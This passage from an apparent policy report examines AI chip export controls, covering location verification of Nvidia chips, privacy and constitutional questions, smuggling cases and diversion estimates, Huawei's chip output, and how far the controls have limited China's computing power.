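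Chinese buyers were much keener on Nvidia's chips than their government was. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought the chips that October. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) cites a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents that found $3.2 billion of projects and equipment deals tied to restricted Nvidia processors. That total includes both planned investments and completed installations.

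The H20 dispute is weak evidence that tracking drives customers away. Beijing had an industrial reason to discourage Nvidia purchases regardless of what was in the chips, and accusations of backdoors provided a convenient justification. Buyers who already expect to break American rules are also unlikely to be typical of cloud companies in Brazil or Malaysia.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues more broadly that some of those other customers will turn to European or Israeli suppliers that seem more neutral. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter. The reasons included concern about American control through the aircraft's software, but also rising costs. Countries can also buy other fighters, while AI companies still have few good substitutes for Nvidia's best chips.

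So tracking probably won't cause a rapid switch to other suppliers, though it may strengthen the case for developing them. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is too recent to show how much customers mind tracking.

Secret tracking may do more harm than an openly declared check. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers they thought smugglers might divert (SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025)). A customer can't inspect or negotiate over a device it doesn't know about. Nvidia's assurances about its own chips also don't cover anything officials may have added to the shipment.

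### Searches, speech and new uses for old records

A chip's location is much less sensitive than what the chip is computing. The Action Fund argues that chip companies already collect data more invasive than location, such as power patterns that could reveal when a customer is training a model. That is a fair criticism of Nvidia, but it is also a reason to be careful about who runs the location checks. Fleet Intelligence, for example, also monitors the health of customers' systems, and an organisation doesn't need that data to detect smuggling.

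Bernabei and colleagues would limit on-chip checks to a few facts, such as snapshots of a model's parameters or whether training has passed a compute threshold, and would exclude the training data. A threshold result reveals almost nothing, but a complete set of parameters is the model itself, which may be the company's most valuable secret.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Court was concerned about how much a person's movements reveal. The location history of a chip that stays in a data centre reveals far less, so the ruling probably offers the chip's owner only limited protection.

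*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is a closer comparison. The Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. BIS's demands for chip records would be easier to defend in court if companies could get such a review before handing the records over.

Most tracked chips will be abroad, however, and many will belong to foreigners. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A data centre owner in Kuala Lumpur would therefore have to rely mainly on contracts and Malaysian law for protection. This makes it more important to limit what the system collects.

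Companies might also object that the government is forcing them to write code. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to break into a terrorist suspect's iPhone. The FBI hired someone else to get into the phone before the court ruled, and Bernabei and colleagues note that this left open whether the government could compel a company to help in this way.

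A tracking law would give the government a stronger position than it had against Apple, because Congress would have explicitly authorised the requirement. The speech objection is more serious for systems that monitor workloads, since researchers might avoid lawful projects if they knew officials could see what they were training.

Records collected for one purpose can also be used for another. Brass and Aarne suggest that location data could help regulators find large clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the models trained there. That may be a good idea, but it is a different purpose from catching smugglers. If Congress approves a register for export controls, it should decide separately whether officials may use the register to supervise AI development.

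### Proving only that a chip is outside prohibited countries

Lessig's two kinds of digital ID, the one that works like a wallet and the one that confirms a single fact, have close equivalents for chips.

| | Full disclosure | Minimal disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What officials receive | Exact coordinates and workloads | "Outside prohibited countries" or "not confirmed" |
| What a thief could learn from the records | Where data centres are and when companies train models | Which chip numbers passed |
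| How it helps to find a missing chip | Gives its last reported position | Shows only that somebody should investigate |

The difference in volume is also large. If 10,000 chips reported their coordinates every hour, they would produce 87.6 million location records a year. A monthly result for each chip would produce 120,000 entries a year, none containing a location.

A minimal system could work like this:

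1. An independent operator knows each chip by a number, while BIS holds a separate list that links the numbers to owners.
2. The chip signs a fresh challenge and then answers timed messages from landmark servers.
3. The operator calculates how far away the chip could be. If the whole area lies outside prohibited countries, the operator records "confirmed" and deletes the timings.
4. If repeated attempts fail, the operator records "not confirmed" and sends BIS the chip's number. BIS looks up the owner and asks for an explanation.

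Brass and Aarne describe such checks as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips, not for governments to monitor them unilaterally. That description is accurate only if owners can choose whether to make the claim, and they have little choice if they would lose their supply of chips by refusing.

The operator also learns more than this single fact. A quick reply to a signal from Singapore shows that the chip is within a few hundred kilometres of the city, and the operator has to locate a chip near a border, such as one in Gdansk, even more precisely. Only a chip that timed the signals itself, as the FlexHEG designers suggest, could keep this information from the operator.

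A confirmed location also doesn't show who is using the chip, so BIS would still need cloud providers to identify their customers.

### Making the promise credible

Owners have to trust that the system is minimal and will stay that way. Publishing the code is a good start, but only if the chip runs that code. The chip can sign a statement about its software. Under the FlexHEG proposal, experts would also take apart a sample of devices and compare them with the published design.

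The law could require the operator to delete timings quickly and ban BIS from using the records for other purposes without new legislation. An auditor could compare every look-up of an owner's name with the failed check or court order that justified it. Vodafone lacked the software that would have made this kind of comparison possible in Greece. CSIS also recommends that the US standards agency, NIST, test the technology with industry and allies before Congress makes it compulsory. Those tests would give foreign buyers evidence that doesn't come only from the seller.

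Perfect privacy is not realistic, at least at first. The original idea for FlexHEG was a chip that enforced agreed rules by itself, so no authority needed to know who owned it or where it was. Its designers concluded that early versions would still need physical inspections, which require a list of owners and locations. They also haven't yet found a practical way to make a chip permanently reject updates that would force it to report to the authorities. Even if they did, governments might not agree to give up that power.

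The designers think the closest practical alternative is a chip that only verifies claims and does not accept forced updates. If a signature scheme became unsafe, a verifier could still stop accepting the old signatures after a certain date, and owners who wanted their chips confirmed would install the new scheme. A chip whose owner refused would keep running, but the register would list it as "not confirmed".

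## How users get around the checks, and how much that matters

A chip that a register lists as "not confirmed" may be broken or may have been smuggled to China. Smuggling is the most direct way around sales controls, but AI developers who cannot buy chips openly can also rent them abroad, buy Chinese ones, or find ways to train models with less computing power. Closing one route makes the others more attractive, much as South Korea's real-name rule pushed users towards foreign websites.

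### The main smuggling cases

The largest case is the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user. They have not said exactly what share of those servers reached China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there.

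One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, who they allege financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is the Singapore company whose ties to Nvidia's chief executive had already caused a scandal. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked it to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement, and apart from the counts Sun admitted, they remain unproven.

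Other cases involve different routes:

- Four people living in the United States face charges of conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.
- Three more allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand, in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.
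- Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

Several of these cases involve a company between the seller and the real user. Jensen Huang told senators that chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". An export licence contains little information about a buyer that far down the chain. The prosecutions also came late. If the allegations are true, the servers shipped in spring 2025 had been in China for ten months before the indictment, and convictions will not recover them.

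### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate from a model based on court cases and press reports. The widely quoted figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS. It is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

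The CNAS researchers ran many simulations with different values for each unknown. They modelled shell companies that re-export small batches bought from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers, buy in bulk and send part of the order to China. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they thought this data was probably unreliable.

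Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total diversion in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. The first method starts with alleged diversions, which add up to almost 300,000 *H100-equivalents* (the number of H100s with the same total peak speed). It subtracts some for false allegations and failed shipments, then adds much more for undetected smuggling. Epoch's central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year.

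The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, and Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The newsletter behind ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* produced a lower figure. Epoch compares the three estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
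| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of its method for counting sales in China.

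Epoch's total for known cases also depends heavily on Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up almost 90% of it. The Megaspeed entry is based on the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch assumed that the two cases involved separate companies, but the December indictment connects them. If some of the same servers appear in both entries, the total counts them twice.

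Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such figures often differ for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so importers had less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs.

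The known cases are probably only part of the total. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, says its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips because it examined only six months of government records. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

### Why prosecution deters so little

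Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch. At those prices, a smuggler could gain up to $100 million, before expenses, on $100 million of servers. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to offset that gain on average, and a front company with no assets could not pay it. Prison is a more serious threat, since conspiring to violate export controls carries a sentence of up to 20 years. But it deters only people American courts can reach, and one of the Super Micro defendants was still a fugitive in March.

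BIS, the agency responsible for catching smugglers, is also small. It had $55 million a year for enforcing export controls, while CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases.

Paying informants could help more than raising penalties. A large scheme needs brokers, executives and shipping staff, and any of them could report it. The Senate has unanimously passed a bill that would pay awards to whistleblowers, according to *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, Rocco's announcement for an advocacy group that supports the bill.

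### Chinese chips as a substitute

Renting chips abroad avoids the risks of smuggling them. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers flew hard drives full of data to Malaysia to build models on Nvidia chips there. The American rule of November 2026 restricts such arrangements, which makes China's own chips more important.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because most are much slower than Nvidia's, they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, is roughly half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

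Press reports of production plans can be misleading. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a target of up to 1.6 million *dies* for 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's recent Ascend chips contain two processor dies each, so the target could mean only 800,000 finished chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Cambricon, another Chinese company, aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, but manufacturing defects and a shortage of memory could prevent this.

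The shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch thinks that about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use foreign memory the company stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. Together, these chips make up a third of Huawei's output. Another half will use slower memory, which suits only some work. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

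CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million processor chips made by TSMC. So much of what counts as domestic production has also relied on evading controls, but at an earlier stage of manufacturing.

SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes most of Huawei's processors, produces fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC. It also takes around eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

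Even so, Chinese developers can use these chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western hardware while they can get it, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable, but will train on domestic chips at a higher cost when they have to. CNAS found that by 2025, only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

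### Needing less computing power

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. They used results from more than 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what the models can do. Progress may also have become faster since 2023.

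In a technical report published in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. It used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

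Better methods help all developers, including those with far more chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A company with few chips can therefore keep matching what the leaders could do a year or two earlier without catching up with them.

Users can also avoid attention by spreading a training run over several sites, so that no single building or cloud provider has enough chips to stand out. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 112 H100s at once, spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The run lasted 42 days, so even with all 112 chips working throughout, it would have cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

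Other groups have since attempted bigger runs of this kind, but slow connections between the sites remain the main difficulty. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it used its own fast network, which a developer trying to avoid detection would not have. Ansari also notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when developers split the work among providers. For now, spreading out a run seems to hide a small model fairly well but a very large one poorly.

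### Why a leaky control can still limit scale

Suppose a country would buy one million AI chips if there were no restrictions. Export controls end legal sales, but smugglers still bring in 150,000 chips at twice the normal price. The rule has failed as a ban, but it has limited scale by cutting the country's supply by 85%. If a chip normally costs $30,000, the country has also paid $9 billion for the smuggled chips, enough to buy 300,000 legally.

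This greatly changes what the country can do. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A million chips could support 31 such runs at once, and 150,000 could support four. The real numbers would probably be lower, because smuggled chips end up with many owners, who also need them to run finished models.

Efficiency gains turn this limit into a delay. The country has between a sixth and a seventh of the chips it wanted. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the country can make up the difference in about 22 months. With the halving times of 5 to 14 months given by Ho and colleagues, the delay is between 14 and 38 months. The country's rivals will have advanced further by then, so the delay's usefulness depends on whether the aim is to stay ahead of the country or to keep it from gaining a particular capability.

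The same leak can defeat the latter aim. A small but seriously harmful model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train would need about 320 H100s for 90 days, or 0.2% of the smuggled supply. To prevent it by controlling chips alone, officials would have to stop more than 99.9% of the million chips from arriving. Epoch cites a Chinese seller who said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, so two such orders would be enough. If another developer has already published a similar model, people could use that instead of training one.

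A government can therefore reasonably use export controls to restrict a rival's total AI computing, but it should not expect them to stop a specific project that needs few chips.

### Lessig's cows and determined buyers

Lessig expected small controls to work because most people do not try hard to get around them. That is fairly true of British visitors to pornography sites, but not of Chinese AI companies, which are few, rich and willing to pay double for a chip. Their government can also finance domestic factories and leave smugglers alone.

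The controls have still limited these buyers, through scarcity and price. A determined company can usually find someone to sell it a few hundred chips, but all such companies together cannot get a million, because the smugglers' capacity is limited and the few manufacturers cannot secretly supply a whole country. In Lessig's terms, this is closer to a market constraint than to a cattle fence. It does not protect a model's files, which one determined person can copy for everyone else.

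Lessig's argument applies better to the companies that smugglers rely on. Most distributors, freight companies and data centres have a legitimate business to protect and little to gain from a forbidden sale, so a modest risk of losing their supply of chips can change what they do. Nvidia, for example, put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. The Super Micro case is a reason not to rely on this too much, since prosecutors say one of the company's founders helped deceive its compliance staff. A single order worth hundreds of millions of dollars can also give an intermediary a strong motive to make a forbidden sale.

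Switching from one route to another also changes how much a regulator can see. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the cloud provider keeps records. If the company smuggles chips into China instead, there are no such records, and if it uses Huawei chips, they have no American licence or tracking function. Stricter rental rules may therefore reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies but also make it harder for the United States to tell how they use what they still have.

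### Have the controls worked?

People who think so can point to the distribution of computing power. Epoch estimates from customs data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

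Export controls are only part of the reason for this gap. American companies would have bought huge numbers of chips anyway, and the Chinese government has blocked purchases of Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to allow.

Sceptics such as CSIS argue that the controls can delay China but not decisively block it. CSIS cites DeepSeek, which built competitive models with chips bought before the restrictions, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. It adds that Beijing has used the controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. Sales figures support part of this argument. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China after official exports of Nvidia's H20 paused in 2025.

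These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Huawei can take over the Chinese market even if that market stays much smaller than it would have been under free trade. Restrictions on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory prevent Huawei from meeting demand. Together, these restrictions have so far slowed China more than they have helped Chinese manufacturers. If the United States blocked only finished chips, the sceptics would probably be right.

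Within a few years, a growing share of China's chips could come from Chinese factories, which American export licences do not cover. Catching more smugglers would not reduce that supply. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Huawei would still be far behind, partly because Nvidia will get more computing power out of each unit of memory.
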